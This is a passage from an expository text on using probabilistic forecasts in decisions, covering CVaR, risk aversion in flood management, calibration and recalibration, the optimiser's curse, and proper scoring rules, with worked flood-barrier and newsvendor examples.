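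Richardson describes a way for users to find their threshold without writing down a utility function or assigning money values. The best outcome (no protection, no event) has a utility of 1 and the worst (an unprotected event) has a utility of 0. The user is then offered a hypothetical choice between paying for protection and taking a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability p and the best outcome otherwise. The threshold is the value of p at which the user has no preference. The method also works for losses that are hard to price, such as injuries. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse.

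### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Banks and insurers often focus on the upper tail of the cost distribution. Value-at-risk at the 95% level is the 95% quantile of cost. Conditional value-at-risk at the same level is the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes. The 99th percentile of monthly cost in Stephenson's warning example was a value-at-risk at the 99% level.

Minimising average cost and limiting the risk of very large losses can lead to opposite decisions. The table shows both decisions for a day at the barrier when the chance of a flood is 0.8%.

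| Action | Expected cost | Value-at-risk (95%) | Conditional value-at-risk (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 8,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Lay sandbags | 9,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 |
| Close | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A user who minimises expected cost leaves the barrier open, and so does one who minimises value-at-risk, which is unaffected by any event with a probability below 5%. A user who minimises conditional value-at-risk closes it. With the barrier open, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the flood (0.8%) and 4.2% with no cost, so their average cost is 1,000,000 × 0.8 / 5 = 160,000.

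For a yes-or-no decision about an event with a probability below 5%, this criterion multiplies the probability by 20 before comparing costs, which lowers the barrier's threshold from 2% to 0.1%. That is very cautious, and many planners use a compromise. *Risk Management (CVaR)*, the manual for the optimisation program mpi-sppy, describes minimising a weighted sum of expected cost and conditional value-at-risk. With equal weights, the barrier's threshold would be about 0.19%.

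Another defect of value-at-risk, which the Fields Institute's *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* points out, is that the figure for two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. If two towns each have an independent 4% chance of a flood that costs 1,000,000, each has a 95% value-at-risk of zero. The chance that at least one floods is 7.8%, so their combined value-at-risk is 1,000,000. Conditional value-at-risk does not have this defect. In this example, it is 800,000 for each town and about 1,030,000 for both together.

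With a list of sampled outcomes, the user can sort the costs of an action and average the worst 5%. Repeating this for every possible action would be slow. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to do it in one calculation, which minimises

η + (average amount by which the cost exceeds η) / 0.05

over both the action and the number η. At the minimum, η is the value-at-risk and the whole expression is the conditional value-at-risk. For the open barrier, η is 0 and the expression is 8,000 / 0.05 = 160,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the method to distributions made of separate scenarios, which is what an ensemble provides.

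### The period and the baseline

The user also has to choose the period over which to limit costs, since limiting the worst 5% of single days is different from limiting the worst 5% of years. The next table compares the costs, in millions, of never closing and always closing when each day has an independent 0.8% risk.

| Days | Never close: average | Never close: conditional value-at-risk (95%) | Always close |
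|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 14 | 20 |

Over one day or 100 days, the cautious user should always close. Over 1,000 days, never closing is cheaper even in the worst 5% of cases, because the good and bad periods largely cancel out. A user who can survive 14 floods in 1,000 days therefore has no reason to apply the criterion day by day, but a user who could not survive the first flood has good reason to do so.

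The answer can also depend on how the user counts a loss. *The Downside Risk-Averse News-Vendor Minimizing Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Gotoh and Takano, 2005) gives formulas for the newsvendor's best order under this criterion. In the sandwich shop with normally distributed demand, a shopkeeper who counts missed sales as a cost and wants to limit the average cost on the worst tenth of days should order about 127 instead of 116.8. This raises the average daily cost from 28.0 to 31.2 and lowers the average on the worst tenth of days from 79 to about 68.

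But a shopkeeper who wants to protect the cash earned on the worst tenth of days should order only about 72. Few customers come on those days, so extra sandwiches are wasted. The smaller order raises average profit on those days from 208 to 251 but lowers the average over all days from 372 to 284. Minimising expected cost leads to an order of 116.8 under either way of counting.

In *A Multiproduct Risk-Averse Newsvendor with Law-Invariant Coherent Measures of Risk*, Choi, Ruszczyński and Zhao (2009) proved that a more risk-averse shop orders less when it sells many identical products with independent demands. The shopkeeper who protects cash here also orders less.

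### A risk-averse flood manager in Quebec

Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, tested whether risk aversion changes which forecast is best. They compared three probabilistic forecasting systems for the Montmorency River, which floods parts of its valley almost every year, using forecasts from 2011–2014 made one to five days ahead. The first, like the Quebec government's operational forecasts, added a spread based on past errors to a single deterministic river forecast. The second ran a 20-member weather ensemble through the same river model, and the third also varied the model's starting conditions.

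A simulated flood manager chose how much to spend on emergency measures after each forecast. Damage depended on which of 12 ranges the river's flow fell into, and each dollar spent prevented a fixed amount of damage until none was left. The researchers estimated the damage prevented per dollar from the city's spending in the 2014 flood. They found the city had spent more than protecting the buildings at risk could justify, so they multiplied the damage by factors from 1.5 to 10 to represent stress, danger and lost trust.

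They used a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, u(x) = −exp(−Ax)/A, where a larger A means a more cautious user. Wealth cancels out of the threshold, which becomes

p > [exp(AC) − 1] / [exp(AL) − 1]

The researchers thought this suitable for a public body, which should not take more risks with its citizens' safety when its finances improve. For the barrier, the threshold is 1.18% when A = 1 per million and 0.64% when A = 2 per million.

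The weather ensembles did better than the first system on a standard accuracy score beyond about 18 hours ahead. A risk-neutral manager was better off with them than with no forecast. But the single forecast with an added spread was the most valuable system when risk aversion was at its highest level (A = 0.01), little spending was allowed several days ahead, and the damage multiplier was above 6. Having no forecast was better than having any of the three when the manager could spend freely at any lead time and the multiplier was low.

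The ensembles often included members with extremely high flows that never occurred. A risk-averse manager gave the worst members the most weight, and so spent heavily preparing for those flows. All three systems predicted floods too often, but the first system did so least. The result is evidence against ensembles with too many extreme members, and Matte and colleagues expect that correcting the probabilities would make the ensembles more valuable.

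The test covered one river with 36 days of flooding, and nobody knows how risk-averse the city's managers are. Matte and colleagues call their values of A small, but whether they are depends on the unit of money. If A = 0.01 applies to thousands of dollars, a manager would pay about $8,200 to remove a 5% chance of losing $100,000. If it applies to dollars, they would pay about $99,700, which is close to planning for the worst member alone. Some officials do ask for the worst case. Matte and colleagues quote a forecaster whose minister demanded it after hearing the best guess for a flood peak in Prague.

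### Later tests

The closest follow-up reached a more favourable result. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, tested forecasts up to 30 days ahead for the Murray River in Australia, using 100-member ensembles from 1991 to 2012. They first corrected the ensembles statistically, which Matte and colleagues had not done. Their measure, relative utility value, has the same form as relative economic value but uses average utility in place of average expense. The two measures are equal for a risk-neutral user who makes a yes-or-no decision from a yes-or-no forecast.

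One study compared a risk-neutral user with three risk-averse ones, who would pay 15%, 43% and 86% of the largest possible flood damage to avoid an even chance of winning or losing that amount. The forecasts were usually worth more to the risk-averse users, especially those for whom protection was expensive.

Risk aversion had a larger effect when the potential damage was larger. In yes-or-no decisions, it made little difference at a threshold of 32 cubic metres per second, which is exceeded 10% of the time, and its effect became noticeable only above about 70, which is exceeded 2% of the time. In the assumed damage curve, a flow of 32 does less than 2% of the maximum damage and a flow of 70 does nearly 20%. The wealth table shows the same pattern, with risk aversion mattering only when the loss was large compared with the owner's money.

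Laugesen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Lala and others, which found that risk aversion had only a minor effect in yes-or-no decisions based on forecasts of extreme rain. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues have since published code for their method in *Software library to quantify the value of forecasts for decision-making* (2026), so other researchers can test it with different damage curves.

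### What these criteria need from a forecast

A decision-maker who rejects minimising expected cost still needs the predictive distribution. Ezio Todini argues this for flood management in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research. Utility, like cost, is often non-linear, so knowing the average outcome is not enough.

On a day with a 1% chance of a flood, the risk-neutral owner leaves the barrier open, while the owner with logarithmic utility and the one who minimises conditional value-at-risk both close it. They weigh the flood differently, but all three use the same 1% probability, which a point forecast of 2 metres would not give them.

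Cautious users also need forecasts with more accurate tails. If a flood has a 0.8% chance, about two-thirds of 50-member ensembles would have no member that predicts it. The conditional value-at-risk of leaving the barrier open would then appear to be zero, and even the most cautious owner would leave it open.

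## When the forecast probabilities are wrong

All of these decisions rely on the forecaster's probabilities. If floods occur on 4% of the days when the forecaster gives a 1% risk, an owner can do every calculation correctly and still make the wrong decision.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. Rain should fall on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and temperatures should fall within a 90% range nine times out of ten. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, regardless of the outcome. A narrow range is sharper than a wide one, and a probability of 2% or 95% is sharper than one of 50%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

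A climatological forecast of 1% every day is calibrated if floods come on 1% of days, but it leads to the same decision every day. Suppose that on the barrier's 100 days with a 4% forecast, the flood risk is really 1% on 50 days and 7% on the other 50. The 4% forecast is calibrated, and an operator who uses it closes the barrier on all 100 days, which costs 2 million. A sharper forecast that separated the two groups would let the operator close on only the 50 riskier days, for 1 million plus an average of 500,000 in flood losses on the other days.

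To check calibration, the user groups past forecasts by stated probability and compares that probability with how often the event occurred in each group. The table shows this check for the 1,000 days at the barrier, with a forecaster who states 1% on days when the true probability is 4%.

| Forecast probability | Days | Floods the forecast implies | Floods that came | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
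| 0% | 880 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 6 | 30% |

The middle row gives good reason to distrust the 1% forecast. If it were correct, four or more floods would occur in 100 days only about 2% of the time. But an incorrect forecast can also go unnoticed by chance. If the true risk were 4%, there would be a 9% chance of seeing one flood or none in 100 days, which would seem consistent with the 1% forecast.

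A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities. Real forecasts take many values, so the analyst has to group them, and the choice of groups can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, during the 2016 rainy season. For one forecasting method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups looked drastically different. The paper's alternative merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises.

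They applied this to 86 forecasts from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble. When 9 to 20 members predicted rain (17% to 38%), it rained on 12.5% of days. When 21 to 42 members did (40% to 81%), it rained on 48.1%. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.15 who acted on the raw forecasts would have protected on every day in the first group, although doing nothing on those days would have cost less overall.

A forecast can pass a calibration check and still be wrong every time. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, whose distribution is always half a standard deviation too high, half a standard deviation too low or 30% too wide, chosen at random. Over 10,000 forecasts these errors cancelled almost exactly, and a standard calibration check did not detect them. Raeth and Ludwig note that the kind of calibration that would ensure the best decisions is hard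 to achieve or verify, and that weaker kinds typically do not ensure them.

### The cost of wrong probabilities

Murphy's result, that probabilities are worth at least as much as other forecasts to every user, holds only if the probabilities are calibrated. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that farmers who take forecasts at face value are sure to benefit, on average, only if the forecasts are calibrated and include what the farmers already know.

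The next table gives the total cost of the 1,000 days, in millions, under two mistakes. In the first, the forecaster gives a probability of 1% on the 100 days when the risk is 4%. In the second, the forecaster gives a probability of 3% on the 880 days with no risk.

| Cost of one closure | Correct probabilities | 4% days labelled 1% | Quiet days labelled 3% | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
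| 20,000 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 200,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

When each closure costs 20,000, the first mistake makes the operator leave the barrier open on the 4% days. This saves 2 million in closures but lets in four floods, so the total cost rises from 2.4 million to 4.4 million. The second mistake makes the operator close every day, which costs 20 million, twice the cost of ignoring the forecast and never closing.

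A wrong probability harms only users whose cost–loss ratio, C/L, lies between the stated probability and the true one. Each day this happens, their expected cost rises by L times the gap between the true probability and C/L. For the first mistake, that is 1,000,000 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 20,000 a day. The operator who pays 200,000 per closure loses nothing from either mistake, because 1%, 3% and 4% are all below that operator's threshold of 20%.

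The sandwich shop is much less sensitive. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 20, but the shopkeeper believes it is 10. The order is then 108.4 instead of 116.8, and the daily cost rises from 28.0 to about 30.8, still well below the 39.9 it costs to order the mean. An overconfident shopkeeper with the right mean always orders between the mean and the best quantity, so a distribution that is too narrow is still better than none. If the shopkeeper believes the standard deviation is 40, the daily cost is 35.6, and above about 46 the distribution is so wide that ordering the mean would be cheaper.

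The shop's cost changes gradually with the order, whereas the operator either closes the barrier or leaves it open. The shop also has moderate costs, but for a product with a critical quantile of 98%, wrongly believing that the standard deviation is 10 roughly doubles the cost, from 4.8 to 10.0.

### Why forecasts are often overconfident

All the members of a physics-based ensemble normally use the same model, so a fault in the model moves them all in the same direction. The members often differ less from each other than their average differs from the truth. Meteorologists measure this with the spread–skill ratio, which divides the spread of the members by the typical error of their average and should be about 1. Wessel and colleagues found that for temperatures over land in 2022, ECMWF's ensemble had a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and 0.88 at five days.

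Understating the spread of a forecast has a large effect on the probabilities of rare events. If errors follow a bell curve and the forecast standard deviation is 70% of the true one, the forecast gives a 2.3% probability of an outcome more than two forecast standard deviations above the average, but the true probability is 8.1%. Beyond three standard deviations, the forecast probability is 0.13% and the true one is 1.8%, about 13 times higher.

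Machine-learning models can be overconfident too, especially if their spread is based on errors on the training data. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested GenCast, NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS ensemble on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. The forecast ranges were mostly too narrow, and the observed values fell outside them more often in extreme weather.

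Wessel and colleagues, however, found that two AI ensembles were well calibrated for heat, one of them an operational version of GenCast. The studies used different records of past weather as the truth, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither record consists of thermometer readings from particular places. When Wessel and colleagues instead compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of record temperatures were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble. A fruit grower should therefore check the forecast against readings from the orchard, even if it is calibrated for the surrounding region.

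### Recalibration

Forecasters can correct a miscalibrated forecast by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. One widely used method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose centre and width come from that comparison. In the version that Wessel and colleagues used, leaving out a seasonal term, it has four steps:

1. For each past day, record the ensemble's mean m, its variance s² and the actual outcome.
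2. Fit a straight line, a + b × m, that predicts the outcome from the mean. This corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.
3. Square the errors that remain and fit a second line, c + d × s², that predicts them from the variance. This corrects the width.
4. For today's forecast, use a bell curve with mean a + b × m and variance c + d × s².

Suppose past river levels give a = 0.1, b = 1, c = 0.09 and d = 1, and today's ensemble has a mean of 3.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A bell curve with the ensemble's own mean and standard deviation gives a 0.6% chance of a level above 4 metres. The corrected curve has a mean of 3.1 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, which raises the chance to 3.6%, so the operator should now close the barrier.

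Correcting temperature forecasts takes little data. In *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018), the best results came from using the latest 40 days for forecasts one day ahead and the latest 200 days for forecasts ten days ahead. Rain needs more data because many days are dry. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) did best with about 720 days, and used 1,500 to 3,000 days for a method that does not assume a particular shape of distribution.

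Estimating the frequency of rare events takes even more data. To estimate a 4% frequency with a standard error of 1 percentage point, a forecaster needs about 380 days with the same forecast probability. The barrier has 100 such days in every 1,000, so collecting 380 would take more than ten years.

Forecasting models change over ten years. Suppose a river model runs 0.3 metres too low, and the correction adds 0.3. If engineers then fix the model, the correction makes every forecast 0.3 metres too high until new data replace the old. This takes as long as the data window, whether that is 40 days or two years. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review, reports that corrected forecasts often get worse temporarily after a model change. Weather centres can avoid this by rerunning the new model on past dates, but this uses computing time that could have gone into better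 forecasts.

Seasons and the climate also change. Estimates from a short window of past data adapt to these changes faster but are noisier. Zhu and colleagues wrote that ensemble biases are generally consistent over time and easy to remove. That is reasonable for the events they studied, which happened 10% of the time, but much less reasonable for rare events such as floods.

Asch and colleagues added a margin to each end of the ensemble's 90% range for, say, temperature five days ahead, and updated the margin after each outcome. It grows by 0.9 of a fixed step when the outcome falls outside the adjusted range and shrinks by 0.1 of a step when it falls inside. The margin is therefore stable only if nine outcomes in ten fall inside, which is the 90% target. In their tests, average coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 of a point after about a month.

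This method works even when conditions change, but it guarantees only that its ranges are right at the stated rate over the long run. A range that covered every possible temperature on nine days and none on the tenth would also be right 90% of the time. For extreme rain, the method brought only a marginal improvement. It also corrects the forecast for each place separately, so a reservoir manager who needs joint forecasts for two rivers would have to restore the links between the rivers afterwards.

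### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost can also mislead a planner. Even if each estimate is correct on average, it has some error, and the lowest estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The proof follows from comparing the chosen action with the one that is truly cheapest. The chosen action's estimated cost is no higher, and its true cost is no lower. Its estimate minus its true cost is therefore at most the cheapest action's estimate minus its true cost, which is zero on average.

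Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which all the options are equally good. On average, the most favourable estimate is too good by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. If three flood defences each truly cost 20,000 a year and the estimates have a standard error of 5,000, the lowest estimate will average about 15,750.

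The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In their corrected figures for three options with true values one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally published (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

Planning with a small sample of scenarios has the same effect. When the power company's ten scenarios happened to leave out the highest demand, it booked 100 MWh. If the other scenarios appeared in their usual proportions, it would expect to pay about 4,400, but the true average cost of that booking is 10,700.

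*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but does not by itself make decisions bad. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the action with the lowest estimated cost is still the best choice, and the planner only needs a larger budget. The planner can get an estimate without this optimism by recalculating the chosen action's cost on fresh scenarios.

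The choice itself can be wrong when some estimates are less certain than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose flood defences of this kind usually cost about 20,000 a year, with a standard deviation of 5,000. A new design has an estimated cost of 14,000 with a standard error of 10,000, and a familiar one has an estimate of 16,000 with a standard error of 1,000. The revised estimate is

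20,000 + w × (estimate − 20,000), where w = 5,000² / (5,000² + standard error²)

For the new design, w is 0.2 and the revised cost is 18,800. For the familiar design, w is 0.96 and the revised cost is about 16,150, so the planner should choose it. If the original estimates were right, this choice would cost an extra 2,000 a year.

Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get the prior distribution, and suggests a method that doesn't need one. The planner sets the highest acceptable cost and picks the option that can tolerate the largest estimation error without exceeding that cost. With a limit of 20,000, the estimate for the new design can be off by 0.6 standard errors and the estimate for the familiar one by 4. With a limit of 15,000, only the new design qualifies. The planner has to justify the limit instead of the prior.

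### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation allows for errors in the forecast probabilities. The planner defines a set of distributions close to the forecast, calculates each action's expected cost under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the action for which this is lowest. Minimising conditional value-at-risk at the 95% level is one example, where the set contains every distribution that makes no scenario more than 20 times as likely as the forecast does.

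An early version is Herbert Scarf's 1958 solution to the newsvendor problem when the shopkeeper knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. The order with the lowest worst-case cost is

mean + (standard deviation / 2) × (√(cu/co) − √(co/cu))

For the sandwiches this gives an order of 115, which costs only about 0.1 a day more than the best order if demand is normally distributed. The extra cost is higher when a missed sale and a leftover have very different costs. The table shows the daily cost for the product with a critical quantile of 98%, where a missed sale costs 4.9 and a leftover costs 0.1.

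| Order | Demand is normal | Demand is skewed | Worst distribution with this mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141.1 (best for normal demand) | 4.8 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| 168.6 (robust) | 6.9 | 8.1 | 14.0 |

The robust order costs 42% more if demand is normal and 9% less if it has the skewed shape described earlier. A shopkeeper with several years of sales records that look normal should probably not use it, but one with a new product might.

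At the barrier, an operator who allows for a flood risk up to 1.5 percentage points above the forecast would close at a forecast of 0.5% instead of 2%. If the forecaster forecasts 1% on the days when the risk is 4%, this operator still closes on them and pays 2.4 million instead of 4.4 million. When a 1% forecast is correct, however, each closure wastes 10,000 on average. A larger allowance protects against larger errors but wastes more money when the forecast is right, so the operator should base it on the errors in past forecasts.

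The allowance does not help with the opposite mistake. If the forecaster gives a 3% probability on the quiet days, the robust operator also closes every day and pays 20 million. Only recalibration would reduce the cost.

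## Judging a forecast by the decisions it leads to

A user choosing between two forecasts, or a weather centre deciding which of two models to run, has to compare them on past cases. Researchers usually do this by averaging a score over many forecasts. Two reasonable scores can rank the same forecasts differently, so the choice of score matters to anyone who will act on the higher-ranked forecast.

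### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) argues that overall rankings should rely only on proper rules, because any other rule can tempt forecasters to report something they do not believe.

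The Brier score is the usual proper rule for a yes-or-no event. It is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A 4% flood forecast scores 0.0016 on a dry day and 0.9216 on a flood day. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the average score they can expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

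which is smallest when p = q.

The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, which is smallest at p = 0 whenever q is below 50%. A forecaster who believed the flood risk was 4% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 0%.

Meteorologists often rank thunderstorm forecasts by the critical success index, which divides the number of hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Loveday and colleagues simulated one forecaster who gave the correct probabilities, one who halved them and one who doubled them. At the best warning threshold for each forecaster, all three scored 0.214 on the index. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.100 for the correct probabilities, 0.106 for the halved ones and 0.125 for the doubled ones.

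Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the penalty is infinite. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, therefore advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities. This matters for any ensemble too small to contain the event.

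### The Brier score as an average cost

In 1966 Allan Murphy linked the Brier score to the cost–loss model. Suppose many users each stand to lose 1, and their cost–loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the forecast is p, users with ratios below p protect and pay their ratio, and the others pay 1 if the event happens. Averaged over all users, the expense is

p²/2 + (1 − p)y

With perfect forecasts, users would pay their cost–loss ratio only when the event was going to happen, for an average expense of y/2. Their average expense with the forecast p is higher by ½(p − y)², which is half the Brier score.

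The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecast's average Brier score divided by that of climatology. By Murphy's result, it is also the share of the possible saving that these evenly spread users would make together. Palmer and Richardson describe it as the average value over all ratios. That is correct if it means the users' total saving divided by their total possible saving, but not if it means the average height of the value curve. For the 1,000 days at the barrier, the skill score is 0.19 and the average height of the curve is 0.11.

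The next table compares those forecasts, labelled A, with an invented alternative, B. Both are calibrated. Forecast A gives a 0% chance of flooding on 880 days, 4% on 100 days and 30% on 20 days. Forecast B gives 80% on 5 days, on which 4 of the 10 floods occur, and 0.6% on the other 995 days.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier skill score | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Average logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.039 |
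| Total cost if a closure costs 20,000 (C/L = 0.02) | 2.4 million | 6.1 million |
| Total cost if a closure costs 500,000 (C/L = 0.5) | 10.0 million | 8.5 million |
| Share of possible saving, users spread evenly from 0 to 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Forecast B has the better Brier score, but using it would cost the barrier operator two and a half times as much. B identifies a few floods with near certainty but gives no useful indication of the others, so it suits a user who acts only on strong evidence.

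Half of the users implied by the Brier score have ratios above 0.5, and only one in eight has a ratio below 0.125. The real ratios that Richardson collected are all between 0.01 and 0.125, and *GenCast* treats 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. The last row of the table is therefore a better guide than the first for users with ratios in these ranges.

The logarithmic score ranks A first because it corresponds to a different set of users. Roulston and Smith show that it equals, up to a constant, the average cost for users whose numbers at each ratio α are proportional to 1/[α(1 − α)]. Many of these users have ratios close to 0, which are common among real users, but just as many have ratios close to 1, which are rare.

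### Looking at every threshold

A Murphy diagram compares forecasts without requiring a choice of one set of users. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposed these diagrams, which plot a forecast's average cost at each decision threshold. If one forecast's curve is lower everywhere, that forecast is better on every proper score. If the curves cross, the better forecast depends on which proper score is used. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the curves crossed for two systems that forecast solar flares.

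Loveday and colleagues drew the diagram for thunderstorm forecasts over the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology make these forecasts by editing automated probabilities. One day ahead, the edited forecasts were as good as or better than the automated ones at most thresholds, but worse for users whose threshold for acting was between 22% and 29%.

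The cause was an office rule that the Bureau's outlook for emergency services should describe thunderstorms as "possible" at probabilities up to about 29% and "likely" above that. Where the outlook said "possible", meteorologists regularly lowered higher probabilities to just below 30%. This helped users with thresholds between 30% and 53%, because the automated probabilities were generally too high. A user with a threshold of 28% still acted on every reduced forecast, and an average score would not have shown either effect.

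### Scoring a whole distribution

For a quantity such as a river level, the most common proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At each possible level z, take the forecast probability that the river will be at z or below, F(z). Subtract 1 if the river did turn out to be at or below z, and 0 if it did not. Squaring the result gives the Brier score for that level, and the CRPS adds these up over all levels:

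CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

where 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. With an ensemble, the same number is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. For a point forecast it is simply the size of the error, so it can compare the two kinds of forecast.

The barrier forecast in the first example gave a 70% chance of 2 metres, 26% of 3 metres and 4% of 5 metres. If those probabilities are correct, the forecast's average CRPS is 0.287 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for a point forecast of 2 metres.

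The continuous ranked probability skill score compares a forecast's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with that of climatology. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds of the forecast quantity, so the skill score is the share of the possible saving that the forecast achieves for users spread evenly over all cost–loss ratios and thresholds. Palmer and Richardson call it perhaps the simplest single measure of a forecasting system's overall value for decisions. In 2014 they wrote that, by this measure, the value of ECMWF's ensemble had doubled in 15 years.

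The barrier operator cares about only one threshold, 4 metres. Suppose a forecaster dropped the 5-metre outcome and gave 3 metres a 30% chance. The average CRPS would worsen by about 1%, from 0.287 to 0.290. But the operator would then leave the barrier open, and the expected cost would double from 20,000 to 40,000.

One remedy is to multiply the squared difference at each level by a weight before adding up, with larger weights where errors matter more. The score remains proper, but the weights still have to be chosen. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) train a neural network to find them by matching the weighted scores to the results of past decisions. This is useful when simulating the decision is slow or takes a lot of computation.

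### Turning a cost function into a score

A user who can write down a cost function can judge forecasts by the costs of the decisions they lead to, without a standard score. For each past forecast, the user finds the action with the lowest expected cost under that forecast, then records what that action would have cost given the actual outcome. The average of these costs is a proper score, because a forecaster who reports their true beliefs leads the user to the action with the lowest expected cost under those beliefs, and no other report can lead to a lower one.

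This score is not strictly proper, because a strictly proper score requires the true probabilities to score better on average than any other report. The operator closes the barrier whether the forecast probability is 4% or 30%, so a forecaster who confused the two would get the same score.

Raeth and Ludwig point out that, conversely, every proper score corresponds to some cost function. A weather centre that ranks models by CRPS has therefore assumed a set of costs, perhaps unintentionally. This would not matter with a perfect forecast, since the true distribution ranks first, or ties for first, on every proper score. But all real forecasts are imperfect, and their ranking can change with the choice of score.

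### Decision calibration

A user also needs to know what a decision is likely to cost. A forecast is decision-calibrated if the cost it implies for the user's best action matches, on average, the cost the user then incurs. Raeth and Ludwig call the difference the cost gap.

A forecaster might state a 1% flood risk on days when the true risk is 4%. If closing the barrier costs 20,000, the operator leaves it open and expects to lose 10,000 a day on average but actually loses 40,000, a gap of 30,000. If closing costs 5,000, the operator closes the barrier and pays the 5,000 expected, so there is no gap. Decision calibration is therefore easier to achieve than ordinary calibration, but it holds only for a particular cost function.

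A forecast can be poor even if the gap between expected and actual cost is small. When closing costs 20,000, an operator who relies on the 1% climatological forecast never closes, expects to lose 10,000 a day and does. The gap is zero, but better forecasts would cut the daily cost by three-quarters. Users should therefore look at the cost before the gap.

### Two ensembles and three decisions

In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Raeth and Ludwig compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, the machine-learning ensemble described earlier. Each had 50 members and made forecasts for 2021 up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig calculated what three hypothetical kinds of user in Europe would have paid with each ensemble.

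In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect a crop that dies at a threshold temperature and is safe 3°C above it. The researchers varied the threshold from −4°C to 4°C. They also varied a number r between 0 and 1, which sets the costs of the two mistakes. Losing the unprotected crop costs 10r, and protecting it needlessly costs 10(1 − r). The grower should protect when the expected share of the crop lost is above 1 − r.

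Fifteen days ahead, the two ensembles had nearly the same CRPS for temperature, but their costs to growers differed much more. The machine-learning ensemble cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which die only at low temperatures, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive crops. The cost gap ranged from 19% smaller for hardy crops to 15% larger for sensitive ones. The differences in the gap remained when both kinds of mistake cost the same, so a simple warm or cold bias probably does not explain them.

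The heat task had the same structure, with thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. Standard scores were again similar. Ten days ahead, the machine-learning ensemble had up to 9% lower costs and an 18% smaller gap at high thresholds. It did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, which a European average would not show.

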